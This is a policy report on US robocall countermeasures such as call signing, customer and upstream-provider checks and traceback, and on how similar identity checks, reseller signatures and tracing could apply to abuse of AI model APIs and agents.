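The FCC blames bad providers first, and then vague rules. The technical standard leaves each company to decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number, and says the company's reputation may depend on how strict it is. But reputation does little to restrain a company that robocallers choose because it is lax. Companies also disagree about what to do when they lack facts about the caller, a problem the FCC calls a "knowledge gap". This happens, for example, when the caller got its number from a different phone company, or when it bought service through one or more resellers and the originating provider has never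 dealt with it.

Supervision of the signers has been light. FCC staff have heard anecdotally that certain Certification Authorities issue a disproportionate number of the certificates behind improper grades. As far as the FCC knows, the Governance Authority has never suspended or removed a Certification Authority. The May 2026 proposals would write the three grades into FCC rules and specify how a provider may establish a customer's right to a number. Either the provider must have assigned the number itself, or the customer must present a certificate from the company that did.

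### The fake Biden calls

Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestation to all the fake Biden calls it put on the network in January 2024, although they showed a spoofed number. The calls had come from Steve Kramer through two other firms, Voice Broadcasting Corp. and Lingo's customer, Life Corp.

Lingo's reasons appear in its settlement with the FCC, which Commsrisk's *US Experience Proves You Cannot Authenticate Calls Without Authenticating Customers First* quotes. Life had certified that it would identify its own customers and had verified their numbers. Lingo had also researched Life in the past and had 16 years of its traffic to go by. It vouched for the caller on that basis, without taking further steps to check whether Life's customers had the right to use the number shown.

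In February 2024 the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying suspicious robocalls. In May it proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo and, on the same day, the $6 million fine against Kramer. The FCC argued in the Lingo case that a provider can't meet the third condition for an A with a blanket agreement that shifts all responsibility onto the customer, as TransNexus' *Lingo FCC compliance plan and lessons for other providers* explains.

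The case caused some unease even inside the FCC. In a statement published with the proposed fine, one commissioner wrote that the case touched on election deepfakes but was "fundamentally" about oversight of STIR/SHAKEN (FCC, 2024). In a separate statement, another commissioner pointed out that Lingo had taken steps to implement the system and was accused of choosing the wrong grade (FCC, 2024). The commissioner wanted to be sure that the agency was not making new rules through an enforcement case.

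The two sides settled in August 2024. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half the proposed fine, in four instalments, according to Baker Botts' *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*. It also had to check each customer's identity and line of business against independent records, and give the A grade only to numbers it had supplied itself (Mintz, *Telephone and Texting Compliance News*, 2024). Lingo said the settlement contained no finding of a violation and that it still believed it had followed every rule.

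A correct grade might not have stopped the calls. Under the standard, Lingo could have given them a B, because it knew Life but had not verified the number. Terminating providers treat a B as one sign among several, and a few thousand calls from a company with a 16-year record might well have got through. The people best placed to stop the calls were at Voice Broadcasting and Life, which were closer to Kramer, but the signature didn't include either company's name.

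Later evidence about Lingo supports this reading. In April 2025 the State AG Task Force (2025), a group of state attorneys general, wrote to Lingo that it was still passing on significant volumes of suspicious calls. Over six months, ZipDX had identified 120 such calls through Lingo from 102 different numbers, and 91 percent of the calls went to people on the National Do Not Call Registry. All 120 had a C attestation. The sample is small, and the calls were suspicious but not proven illegal. If the sample is typical, Lingo had stopped overstating what it knew about suspicious calls but was still carrying them.

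The cases against Kramer had mixed results. In September 2024 the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) imposed the $6 million penalty for spoofing, with one commissioner dissenting. In December the FCC referred the debt to the Justice Department, as it does when someone fails to pay. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all the state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, although he admitted organising the calls (Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025)). The acquittal did not affect the federal penalty.

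### Did signing reduce robocalls?

The figure most often cited in favour of STIR/SHAKEN is an 11 percent fall in robocalls from 2021 to 2022. The Congressional Research Service, citing TNS, says the system "is credited with" this decline. The underlying numbers are in TNS's *Your Questions Answered* (2023), which puts unwanted robocalls at 78.9 billion in 2021 and 70 billion in 2022.

Unwanted robocalls fell by more before signing could have had much effect. The same source counts 106.9 billion in 2019. The total had dropped by 28 billion, or 26 percent, by 2021, and the first signing deadline came only in the middle of that year. Something else was reducing the number of calls, and it may have continued to do so in 2022. The pandemic is one candidate, since TNS calls 2019 the pre-pandemic peak.

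The press release behind the 11 percent figure, TNS (2023), attributes the 2022 decline to both signing and tougher enforcement that year. The figures don't separate their effects.

Unwanted calls also shifted toward VoIP numbers, whose share rose from 61 percent in 2021 to 73 percent in 2022, according to TNS's *Robocall volume dropped slightly in 2023* (2023). Multiplying these shares by each year's total gives about 48 billion unwanted VoIP calls in 2021 and 51 billion in 2022. Unwanted calls from all other numbers fell from about 31 billion to 19 billion. Signing and enforcement may have made it harder to place robocalls through the big carriers, leading some robocallers to move to small internet-phone companies. If so, the measures worked where carriers applied them, and the net fall in calls understates their effect there but overstates their long-run benefit to the public. The totals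 can't confirm this because they don't track individual robocallers.

Another problem is that signing is supposed to prevent spoofing, but TNS counted all unwanted robocalls, including many from numbers the caller was entitled to use. A better test would use the staggered deadlines. If signing works, spoofed calls from large providers should have dropped after June 2021 compared with those from small providers, which had another year or two to comply. The 11 percent figure is not based on such a comparison. The Congressional Research Service concedes that the effect on total robocalls is hard to pinpoint.

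*Robocalls* is more critical of STIR/SHAKEN. It cites researchers who in 2020 looked forward to the system as the first widespread cryptographic authentication in telephony and who later published explanations of why it had failed to reduce robocalls. They concluded that it can't completely authenticate calls that come from abroad or cross an old circuit, and that robocallers have adapted to both weaknesses.

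The FCC told Congress in December 2025 that the framework is effective at authenticating caller ID when companies implement it as designed. Critics consider this an easy test to pass. In its first assessment in 2022, the agency considered only whether the system could authenticate caller ID. Before the second, it asked whether it should also consider the effect on illegally spoofed calls or on illegal robocalls in general, according to Mondaq's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). Its conclusion is still about the technology and provides little evidence about results on a network where about half the calls arrive unsigned.

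One critic, Eric Priezkalns, the publisher of Commsrisk, compares a signature to a tamper-proof label that says someone has checked the contents of a box. The label is useless if nobody looked inside, even if it can't be faked. He argues that the FCC created the label but never wrote rules for the inspection, and that it played up the deepfake in the Lingo case to distract from this failure.

Priezkalns's account of the FCC's motives is speculation, but the agency has largely come to agree with him on the substance. In its 2026 proposals, the FCC attributes improper grades to a lack of specific rules about what providers must check, and it would tie A and B grades to customer checks. The two sides don't really disagree about the facts. The cryptography works, as the FCC says, but Priezkalns is right that most of the protection was always going to depend on checks by providers whom the callers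 pay.

### Blocking domestic numbers on calls from abroad

A gateway provider can stop some spoofed calls without trusting any signature, because it knows when a call has arrived from another country and can see whether the number shown is domestic. Most genuine calls from abroad don't show a domestic number. A rule against calls that do would have required Voxbeam to refuse the fake bank calls it took from Axfone.

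Britain has relied on this approach. Its regulator, Ofcom, tells phone companies to block calls from abroad that show British landline numbers, and in 2024 it decided not to adopt a signing system for now. Mobile numbers are harder to handle because a traveller calling home from a foreign network legitimately shows a domestic number. The gateway provider has to check whether the phone is really abroad before blocking the call. Businesses that use foreign call centres also need an exception.

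In October 2025, the FCC asked whether to prohibit foreign callers from spoofing US numbers and whether to mark calls from abroad with a special area code, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025).

How much the United States would gain depends on where its scam calls enter the network, and the evidence on that is confusing. About half of all tracebacks ended at a foreign origin in 2020, but fewer than 10 percent did by 2025. These figures rely on where providers say they are based. Tracebacks in 2025 turned up 30 or more new providers a month, most of which claimed to be in the United States, and some had registered under stolen identities. If a foreign scammer opens an account with one of these companies over the internet, the scammer's calls look domestic to the next carrier, so the block would miss them.

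Blocking at the border still has a clear advantage over signing, because the company applying the rule relies on what it can observe itself and doesn't have to trust the company that passed it the call. Blocking also works on unsigned calls. But it covers only one route into the network, and scammers can take another.

### Signatures for AI requests

Model providers already have most of what signing was meant to give phone companies. Each API request carries a secret key that belongs to one account, so the provider knows which account sent it. A fraudster can steal another customer's key, much as scammers have hacked calling platforms, but can't impersonate a customer just by entering their name, the way a spoofer enters someone else's phone number. Requiring signatures on direct requests would therefore add very little.

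When a request comes through a reseller, however, the model provider is in Lingo's position, because it knows its customer but not its customer's customer. A regulator could require resellers to attach a signed record to each request that identifies the end user and grades how well the reseller knows that user. This would be easier than in telephony, because the whole route runs over the internet and no old equipment strips out the signature.

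The grades would be no more reliable than the resellers. A proxy network like the one Anthropic found would give everyone the equivalent of an A, and honest resellers could pass on assurances they hadn't checked, as Life did. A model provider would do better to follow the terms that the FCC imposed on Lingo, and give its highest level of trust only where it has verified the facts itself or against independent records. The protection would then come from the customer check, since the signature only passes on the result.

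A signature also doesn't show intent. A fraudster can ask a model to write a polite warning from a bank's security department while using their real name, an honest reseller and a valid signature. The phone network has the same problem with scammers who call from their own numbers. A model provider at least has the text of the request, which is better evidence of purpose than any signature's grade.

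Signed requests from resellers could still help a model provider by linking abuse to the same name over time. Signatures on phone calls have been most informative when used this way. ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it analysed, when the FCC's register listed more than 10,000 providers. If every reseller had to sign under one lasting identity, a model provider could compare their rates of abuse and drop the worst. This fails if resellers can easily return under new names, and the steady supply of new phone companies suggests many would.

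The nearest existing counterpart to caller authentication is a proposal called Web Bot Auth, which applies at a later stage, when an AI agent visits a website. An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks, such as buying a ticket, on other companies' websites. The website is in the same position as the terminating provider in a phone call, because it can't check the visitor's claimed identity. Any program can claim to be a well-known company's agent by copying the text that agent uses to identify itself.

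Web Bot Auth replaces that text with a signature. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request and includes a pointer to the key, which the website fetches to check the signature. In 2025, OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in a similar way, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, the standards body that developed the STIR protocols, took up work on a common standard. Signing is still optional for agent operators, whereas US law requires phone companies to sign calls.

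Also unlike STIR/SHAKEN, the proposal has no authority that decides who may sign. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, so a valid signature shows only that the request came from whoever controls that address. The signature also carries no grade, so the operator makes no claim about the person who instructed the agent. For example, a website can tell that a ticket order came from a particular company's agent, but not whether the card is stolen.

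Leaving out the grade may be wise, because an operator that earns money from its users would have the same reason to vouch for all of them as a small phone company has to give every robocaller an A. But even without grades, if websites admit signed agents more readily than unsigned ones, fraudsters will look for an operator that accepts anyone or a key they can steal. Websites can limit the damage by tracking fraud and complaints for each operator and using that record to decide whom to admit.

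## Does checking customers stop abuse?

The grade on a signed call is only as reliable as the signing company's knowledge of its customer. US rules already require phone companies to have that knowledge. Under the FCC's know-your-customer (KYC) rule, an originating provider must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls. These measures must include "knowing its customers" and exercising due diligence, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). But the rule doesn't specify which documents to collect, which databases to consult or what events should prompt another check.

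Whether a provider complies depends largely on how "effective" is interpreted. It could mean that any scam call that gets through proves the measures failed, or that a provider only has to make a reasonable effort, even though some scammers will fool it.

A companion rule, know your upstream provider (KYUP), covers calls that arrive from other phone companies. Every provider must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies handing it calls aren't using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. The duty covers only companies that hand it calls directly. In the Blue-Grace case, RGTN had to know TheSwissXperts, but the rule didn't require it to know GUGUcompany, which was one step further back.

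### The Telnyx case

In February 2024 two new customers opened accounts with Telnyx, the calling company whose short-call fees were discussed earlier. Telnyx collected their names, email addresses, physical addresses and internet addresses. The names and physical addresses were fake, and Telnyx did nothing more to verify them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Telnyx LLC for Alleged Robocall Violations* (2025). The customers paid in Bitcoin, which the FCC said helped them hide, though it didn't base its case on the Bitcoin payments.

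Over two days, the account holders placed 1,797 calls posing as the FCC's Fraud Prevention Team. Devine, Bagg and Smith point out in *HWG LLP Client Advisory* that the FCC has no such team and that some of the people who answered worked for the FCC. Telnyx cut off the accounts and reported the calls to the agency.

A year later, on February 4, 2025, the FCC proposed a fine of $2,500 for each call, for a total of $4,492,500. It was the agency's first case under the KYC rule. One commissioner dissented, citing a Supreme Court decision on agencies' power to impose fines, according to *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025).

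Telnyx (2025) denied the allegations, saying it had done "everything and more than the FCC has required" and that the FCC's regulations had never demanded perfection. Some telecom lawyers were sympathetic. Roth Jackson's *Vague Rules Strictly Enforced* objects that the FCC multiplied one or two failures to check a customer by the number of calls that followed. Devine and colleagues note that the FCC first set out the enhanced checks it expected in the notice accusing Telnyx, which would mean that Telnyx did not know the details of the standard beforehand.

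The FCC still has a good answer on the central point, because a company that records whatever a customer types into a form without checking it hardly knows that customer in the ordinary sense of the word. The vagueness defence is stronger against the size of the fine than against the finding. The case may also discourage providers from reporting their own mistakes, if they expect that doing so will lead to a $4.5 million penalty.

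In *Settlement Unlikely in Telnyx Robocall NAL* (2025), lawyers told Communications Daily that they expected the FCC to seek all of the money or none of it. By December 2025, the FCC had done neither. TCPAWorld's *Telnyx Tells FCC to Back Off* (2025) reports that Telnyx complained that month about an FCC footnote citing the Telnyx case as an example of action against "bad actors". Telnyx objected that nobody had yet found it liable for anything.

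### What phone companies might have to check

On April 30, 2026, the FCC proposed a much more detailed version of the rule. DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026) describes it as a move from a principle to a compliance framework. Most of the proposal consists of questions about what to require. The FCC's *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026) asks whether providers should have to collect a customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and second phone number before letting the customer place a call. High-volume customers would also have to state what they want the service for and give the internet address they will call from.

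The provider would then check these facts. It might ask an ordinary customer for a copy of an identity document. For a high-volume customer, it could check company formation records, a state certificate of good standing, independent evidence of the address, and the customer's website or shopfront. The FCC lists warning signs that should prompt closer scrutiny, such as a virtual office, a very new website or email address, and payment in cryptocurrency.

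A check at sign-up is a poor guide to what a customer does later, so the FCC also asks when a provider should repeat it. Providers could repeat it at a fixed interval, such as every year, or when a customer's behaviour changes, for example when a US company starts calling from a foreign internet address or a dormant account suddenly sends large volumes of traffic. Providers would keep the records for four years after the customer leaves, which matches the time limit for bringing spoofing cases.

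These checks would have had mixed results in the cases already described. The Telnyx customers would have needed false documents as well as false names, and a comparison with public records might have shown that their addresses were false. Lingo would have learned nothing useful by checking Life Corp., a long-established company, because the deception came from a customer of Life Corp.'s customer. Axfone's sudden return after six years of inactivity fits the dormant-account warning almost exactly, but Axfone was another phone company, so the duty to notice would have come from the upstream rule.

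The FCC also proposes to write the $2,500 per-call penalty into its rules. The fine for one call would equal the carriers' revenue from about five million six-second calls. A million scam calls would produce a base fine of $2.5 billion, far more than any small VoIP company could pay. The per-call amount therefore matters more to firms with assets, like Telnyx, than to the two-person companies that carry much of the traffic.

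In return for the extra work, the FCC may offer providers a safe harbour, which would protect them from penalties if they follow stated precautions. The agency asks whether to protect those that meet a baseline, use an accredited outside verifier or run effective automated checks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) highlights the option of automated checks. A safe harbour would address Telnyx's complaint about vagueness, but a fixed list of precautions would also show scammers what to forge.

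The FCC gives little support for its tentative conclusion that the extra expense will be minimal. It reasons that many providers already check their customers. The expense may be minimal for those providers, but the rule is meant to change the ones that don't check. By the FCC's count, about 91 percent of wired phone companies are small businesses, with up to 1,500 employees. The FCC also doesn't estimate, in its cost-benefit discussion, how many illegal calls the checks would prevent.

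Experience with mobile phones suggests caution about whether checking customers stops abuse. Many countries require identification to buy a prepaid SIM card. The GSMA reported in *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Cards* (2016) that it had found no empirical evidence of a direct effect on crime, and that Mexico had repealed its scheme after three years. The GSMA represents the operators who pay for registration, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that registration has no effect. Still, if registration had sharply reduced fraud in some country, its supporters would presumably have published the figures.

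### Upstream companies and resold numbers

The KYUP proposal, from May 2026, would replace "reasonable and effective steps" with a list of checks. A provider would confirm that its upstream neighbour has an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database and that the entry and the attached plan are complete. If the neighbour claims to sign calls, the provider would confirm that the neighbour holds the token needed for a certificate. It would also check whether the neighbour is on certain national security and enforcement lists. Mintz's *Robocall Enforcement Continues Shift Upstream* describes the combined effect of the two proposals as "deputizing" phone companies to keep bad actors out.

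The first of these steps alone would have stopped Voxbeam, since the FCC says Axfone wasn't in the database. But all four are checks on paperwork, so a scammer who registers a new company under a stolen identity and files a complete plan would pass until someone looked at the company's traffic.

Scam callers also need to obtain phone numbers, unless they call from numbers they have no right to use. The US numbering administrator issues numbers to phone companies, including internet-phone companies with permission to apply directly. Those companies can sell the numbers to others, who may resell them. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said in a statement on the numbering proposal that most of the agency's robocall investigations had involved resold numbers (FCC, 2026). Each sale puts another company between the number and its user, and callers who can buy numbers in bulk can discard each one before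 blocking software flags it.

In March 2026 the FCC therefore asked whether to restrict resale to a single level. A company that gets numbers from the administrator could sell them to one other provider, which could give them to its own customers but not to another reseller. Investigators would then have at most two companies to ask. The FCC also considered tracking the numbers resellers hold and making resellers certify that they comply with robocall rules.

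The FCC has moved faster on companies that get numbers directly. In December 2025 it extended its certification duty to every internet-phone company with direct access, including those with older permissions, which had been exempt. On November 19, 2026, it added national-security certifications for both new and existing holders (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). The same vote barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). It also restricted internet-phone companies that use equipment from firms such as Huawei and ZTE (WVOC, 2026, *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access*).

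| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Detailed customer checks and a $2,500 fine per call | Proposed April 2026; apparently still pending |
| Detailed checks on upstream providers | Proposed May 2026; apparently still pending |
| Limit on reselling numbers, and certification by resellers | Proposed March 2026; apparently still pending |
| Robocall certification by all internet-phone companies with direct access to numbers | Adopted December 2025 |
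| National-security certification, and the bar on three Chinese carriers | Adopted November 19, 2026 |

The adopted measures govern who may receive numbers from the administrator. The problem Carr described arises later, when recipients resell the numbers, and reports of the November vote mention no limit on resale. Certification also depends on the certifying company's honesty. Mintz describes one provider, Mexico IP Phone, that allegedly used a forged document in the FCC's name to seek direct access to numbers.

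### Copying a model through false accounts

Anthropic's February 2026 account of the copying campaigns is the best public evidence of what large customers do when they can't get access to an AI model under their own names. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so the three Chinese developers used false accounts. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with just over 150,000 exchanges. Moonshot's had 3.4 million, and MiniMax accounted for the rest.

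The developers reached Claude through resellers like the proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The campaigns' 16 million exchanges were spread over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 each. At an assumed five cents per exchange, an account with average use would have spent about $33, less than many hobbyists spend. Usage surely varied between accounts, but a rule that checks only big spenders would have missed most accounts of this size.

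Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts. In the DeepSeek case it saw identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It could not have seen these in any single customer's file, just as no single call exposed Axfone. In response, Anthropic improved its detection and tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent customers most often exploited. Those programmes exist to help people who have little money or history, so the tighter checks fall on the customers a provider would least like to turn away.

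### What AI companies ask for

AI companies have begun to ask some customers for identification, usually in exchange for a more capable model or fewer restrictions. No US rule like the FCC's appears to have prompted this.

OpenAI introduced such a check for API customers in 2025. According to its help page *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI requires a government-issued identity document from a supported country before an organisation can use certain advanced models. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit helps defend against account farms, since a reseller would need 20,000 documents to verify 20,000 accounts within that period. OpenAI added a separate route for security work in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of a team.

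For some uses of Claude, Anthropic requires customers to show a physical photo ID through an outside verification company, and they may also have to take a live selfie, according to its help page *Identity Verification on Claude* (2026). Anthropic has restricted access to its most sensitive abilities further. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws only to selected organisations.

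Google has relied more on payment history. According to its 2025 rate-limit page, Gemini API customers got higher limits once they had linked a billing account, and higher ones still after they had spent $250 and then $1,000, with a 30-day wait. But Google opened its cloud service for copying a person's voice only to approved customers, and required a recording in which the speaker consents. That requirement is relevant to the fake Biden calls because Kramer could hardly have supplied the president's consent.

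These arrangements resemble the FCC's idea of asking more of riskier customers. Phone companies can sort customers only by volume and type of business, but an AI company can also sort them by what they will use the model for. Intended use is often a better guide to possible harm, because one convincing voice clone may do more damage than a million translated menus.

None of the companies has published figures on how much abuse its identity checks prevent, so the value of those checks remains as uncertain as that of the phone rules.

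### Checks by compute providers

A customer can avoid a model provider's checks by renting computers and running or training a model there. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make compute providers verify the customers who rent the most computing power. The government and industry would agree on a threshold high enough to spare ordinary users and revise it as technology changes. Providers would identify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over export controls on chips, because a provider can suspend a customer at any time, while a country can't easily take back a chip it has sold.

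The provider can estimate a customer's use from its own records:

computing used = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days. The total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of the 10²⁶ that a US executive order of October 2023 used as a reporting threshold. A customer that split a larger job among several providers could avoid notice by staying below the threshold at each, much as robocallers spread their calls, unless the providers shared information.

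By the same arithmetic, a fraudster who rents one such chip to run an open-weight model would need almost 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Egan and Heim designed their scheme to reveal who is building very powerful models, and it would not identify someone who writes scam scripts on a rented machine. Any threshold low enough to include that person would also cover nearly every cloud customer.

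In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that came closer to covering everyone. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers of any size, collecting their name, address, payment source, email address, phone number and IP addresses. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks, and cloud companies would have had to drop resellers that didn't. The rule would also have required reports when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Companies with an approved programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, which is close to the safe harbour that the FCC is considering.

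The rule was still a proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting duty. He left in place the January 2021 order behind the identity checks, so Commerce could still finish that half of the rule. American cloud companies had only a draft rule, whereas American phone companies have had a binding duty to know their customers for years.

### Stolen identities, small developers and privacy

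A customer check works badly against someone who has another person's documents, but it helps more when the abuser needs many accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that a usable stolen identity costs $20. Someone who wants one script for a phone scam pays $20 and may steal thousands of dollars. Opening a network of 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000, plus more to replace any the provider closes. That would hurt a small reseller, but a company trying to copy a leading model might consider it cheap.

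Checking customers can leave useful evidence even when it doesn't deter abuse. A reused document or selfie links accounts that otherwise look unrelated. The FCC similarly says its own proposal would help investigators find scammers as well as keep some of them off the network. But a provider loses most of the check's value if it stores documents without comparing new ones with old ones.

Honest newcomers are harder to protect. A developer who works from home, registered a website last month and has no company yet would trip several of the FCC's warning signs. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 new customers intend abuse, and the signs appear in 80 of them and in 990 of the 9,900 honest customers. If the provider refuses all 1,070 people it flags, it turns away about 12 honest customers for each abuser. If it asks them for one more document instead, most lose only a few minutes.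 Whenever abusers are rare, even a fairly good warning sign will mostly flag honest people.

Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A journalist under an authoritarian government may not want a foreign company to hold a copy of their passport alongside everything they have asked a model. This worry is more serious for AI than for phone service, because a phone company normally has a list of numbers while a model provider has the full text. Paying by card already reveals a name to the provider in most cases, but a card number is much easier to replace than a passport or a face.

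Hackers also target stored records. A group known as Salt Typhoon broke into American phone companies and stole call records, according to WVOC. The FCC's four-year retention period would add copies of identity documents to what such a group could steal, and the agency asks whether companies would need stronger security. One remedy is to have an outside verifier examine the documents and give the provider only the result. The verifier would then be the more attractive target, but it wouldn't have customers' prompts.

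### A tiered scheme

These are objections to checking every customer in the same way. Stricter checks for customers who could do more harm would avoid some of these problems. The spending levels below are illustrative, and a customer belongs in the highest row that applies.

| Customer | What the model provider checks |
|---|---|
| Spends under $100 a month on general models | Working email address, phone number and payment method; links to other accounts |
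| Spends $100 to $5,000 a month | Identity of one responsible person, or an entry in a company register; one account per identity unless the customer explains why it needs more |
| Spends over $5,000 a month | Company records, owners, intended use and expected volume; a new check if use changes sharply |
| Wants a high-risk ability at any level of spending, such as voice copying or a model with fewer limits on security work | Identity, employer or institution, purpose, and the names of the people who will use it |
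| Resells general access at any level of spending | Everything required of the largest customers, plus the reseller's own procedure for checking customers |

Accounts that share a payment method and act in coordination should face the checks that apply to their combined spending. Otherwise, the accounts in the copying campaigns would stay in the first row, at about $33 each, although together they would have spent around $800,000 at the same assumed price.

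Tiering keeps the cost down. A provider with 100,000 customers might need to run identity checks on 7,500 of them at $2 each and full reviews on 500 at $200 each. The total would be $115,000, or $1.15 per customer. A full review of everyone would cost $20 million. These prices are also guesses, and they leave out the cost of losing customers who give up when asked for a document.

The reseller should attach to each request a code that stays the same for each end customer, the level of check the customer passed, and the customer's country. It should keep the customer's real name itself and hand it over when the law requires. The code lets the model provider count one customer's requests and cut that customer off without punishing the reseller's others. Using a code instead of a name also protects the reseller's business, because few resellers would give customers' names to a provider that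 could then approach those customers directly.

Resale should stop at one level, as the FCC has suggested for phone numbers. Otherwise the code may identify only another reseller. But the scheme needs a narrow definition of reselling, because thousands of ordinary apps pass their users' text to a model. A recipe app that answers only cooking questions doesn't give its users general access to the model, and should not have to verify their identities.

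The scheme would still miss whoever wrote the fake Coinbase script, who would spend a few cents on a general model, stay in the first row and show no identity document. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that person would mean asking nearly every customer for identification, and a person with a $20 stolen identity could still pass the check. Only a provider that followed the scheme would have asked Kramer's acquaintance for a name, a purpose and the speaker's consent before allowing the president's voice to be copied. A hidden network of resellers would not pass on any codes, so the provider would still have to detect the network from its traffic.

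## How is a scam call traced, and could AI misuse be traced the same way?

When a company checks a customer, it records a name, or at least a payment method and an internet address. Investigators can use those records only if they know which company to ask. On the phone network, they find out through traceback, in which each company that carried a suspect call names the company it received the call from.

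### A traceback through five companies

Suppose a woman in Ohio finds a voicemail from her bank's "security department", and the caller ID shows the bank's real number. She flags the message as a scam in her voicemail app, YouMail, which sends the recording, both phone numbers and the time of the call to the Industry Traceback Group (ITG). An ITG staff member decides the call is probably fraudulent and opens a case in the group's online portal. Five companies carried the call, but the ITG knows only the last one, Company E, because it serves the woman's number.

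Company E searches its billing records for a call to that number at that time and finds that it came from Company D. It enters D's name in the portal, the ITG asks D the same question, and so on up the chain.

| Company asked | Role | Answer | Hours taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Terminating provider | The call came from D | 2 |
| D | Intermediate provider | The call came from C | 4 |
| C | Intermediate provider | The call came from B | 20 |
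| B | Intermediate provider | The call came from A | 23 |
| A | Originating provider | Name and details of the customer who placed the call | 11 |

This trace takes 60 hours. Spoofing doesn't defeat it, because the companies use the displayed number only to find the call in their records and don't need to know who owns it.

Since January 2024, every company has had 24 hours to answer a traceback request, so a trace through five companies would take five days if each used the full time. The deadline also applies to requests from the FCC and from civil and criminal law enforcement, according to JSI, a telecom consultancy. The previous rule required only a full and timely response. *Jäger* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2024) reports that before Congress gave traceback a legal basis in 2019, a single trace could require several subpoenas and take many months.

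If Company B ignores the request, the trace stops. The ITG has B's name from C's answer but can't identify A or the caller. The Blue-Grace trace ended this way when GUGUcompany failed to reply. A company can also answer falsely, and some carriers rewrite or strip routing data, which makes it hard to match one company's records with the next one's. *Effective and Efficient Automated Spam Call Traceback Schemes* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that traces through four or five carriers often fail for this reason.

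The ITG cannot punish anyone, but it can refer a completed trace to the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department or state attorneys general. Enforcement authorities can also look up results in the portal themselves, according to *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026), by a lawyer who helped set up the ITG's work.

### Who can start a trace

Requests generally come from carriers on the ITG's steering committee, analytics companies such as YouMail, law enforcement, and organisations whose names scammers use. The ITG may charge these organisations a fee. It can also open a case itself.

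The FCC lists three conditions for a trace. The information must come from a credible and verifiable source, the ITG's staff must judge the traffic to be fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case must justify using the group's limited resources. USTelecom, which runs the ITG, warns that it can't guarantee that it will complete every trace requested. Adei and colleagues describe a "skeleton staff" of a few employees who complete about 300 traces a month.

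The ITG can move quickly when a case is urgent. In May 2025, West Virginia police asked for help with an anonymous threat to a rural high school. Within hours, the ITG found the originating provider and the calling number, which helped the police establish that the call wasn't local, according to the ITG's director (Bercu, 2025, *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*).

The law requires the tracing body to be a neutral third party, as the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Letters of Intent to Become the Registered Industry Consortium* (2026) explains. Critics question whether a trade association for phone companies can be neutral about calls its members carry. The FCC invites other candidates every year, but nobody else applied in 2024 or 2025.

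### What the numbers cover

The latest full-year figures are for 2024. The FCC published them in December 2025 and asked for the 2025 data in March 2026, in *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Traces of live calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Completed traces after which the originating provider warned or cut off the caller | 84% | 69% |

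The FCC says the total number of traces rose, so the live-call traces seem to be in addition to the robocall traces. That would make about 5,000 traces in 2024, up from 4,300. The FCC doesn't explain why a smaller share led to a warning or disconnection.

The 2024 traces identified 714 providers, 275 of them new to the ITG. TransNexus reports 30 or more new providers a month in 2025, a rate that would bring at least 360 over the year. Bercu told Congress that scammers abandon a shell company once it is detected and return under another name, so there may be fewer new owners than new providers.

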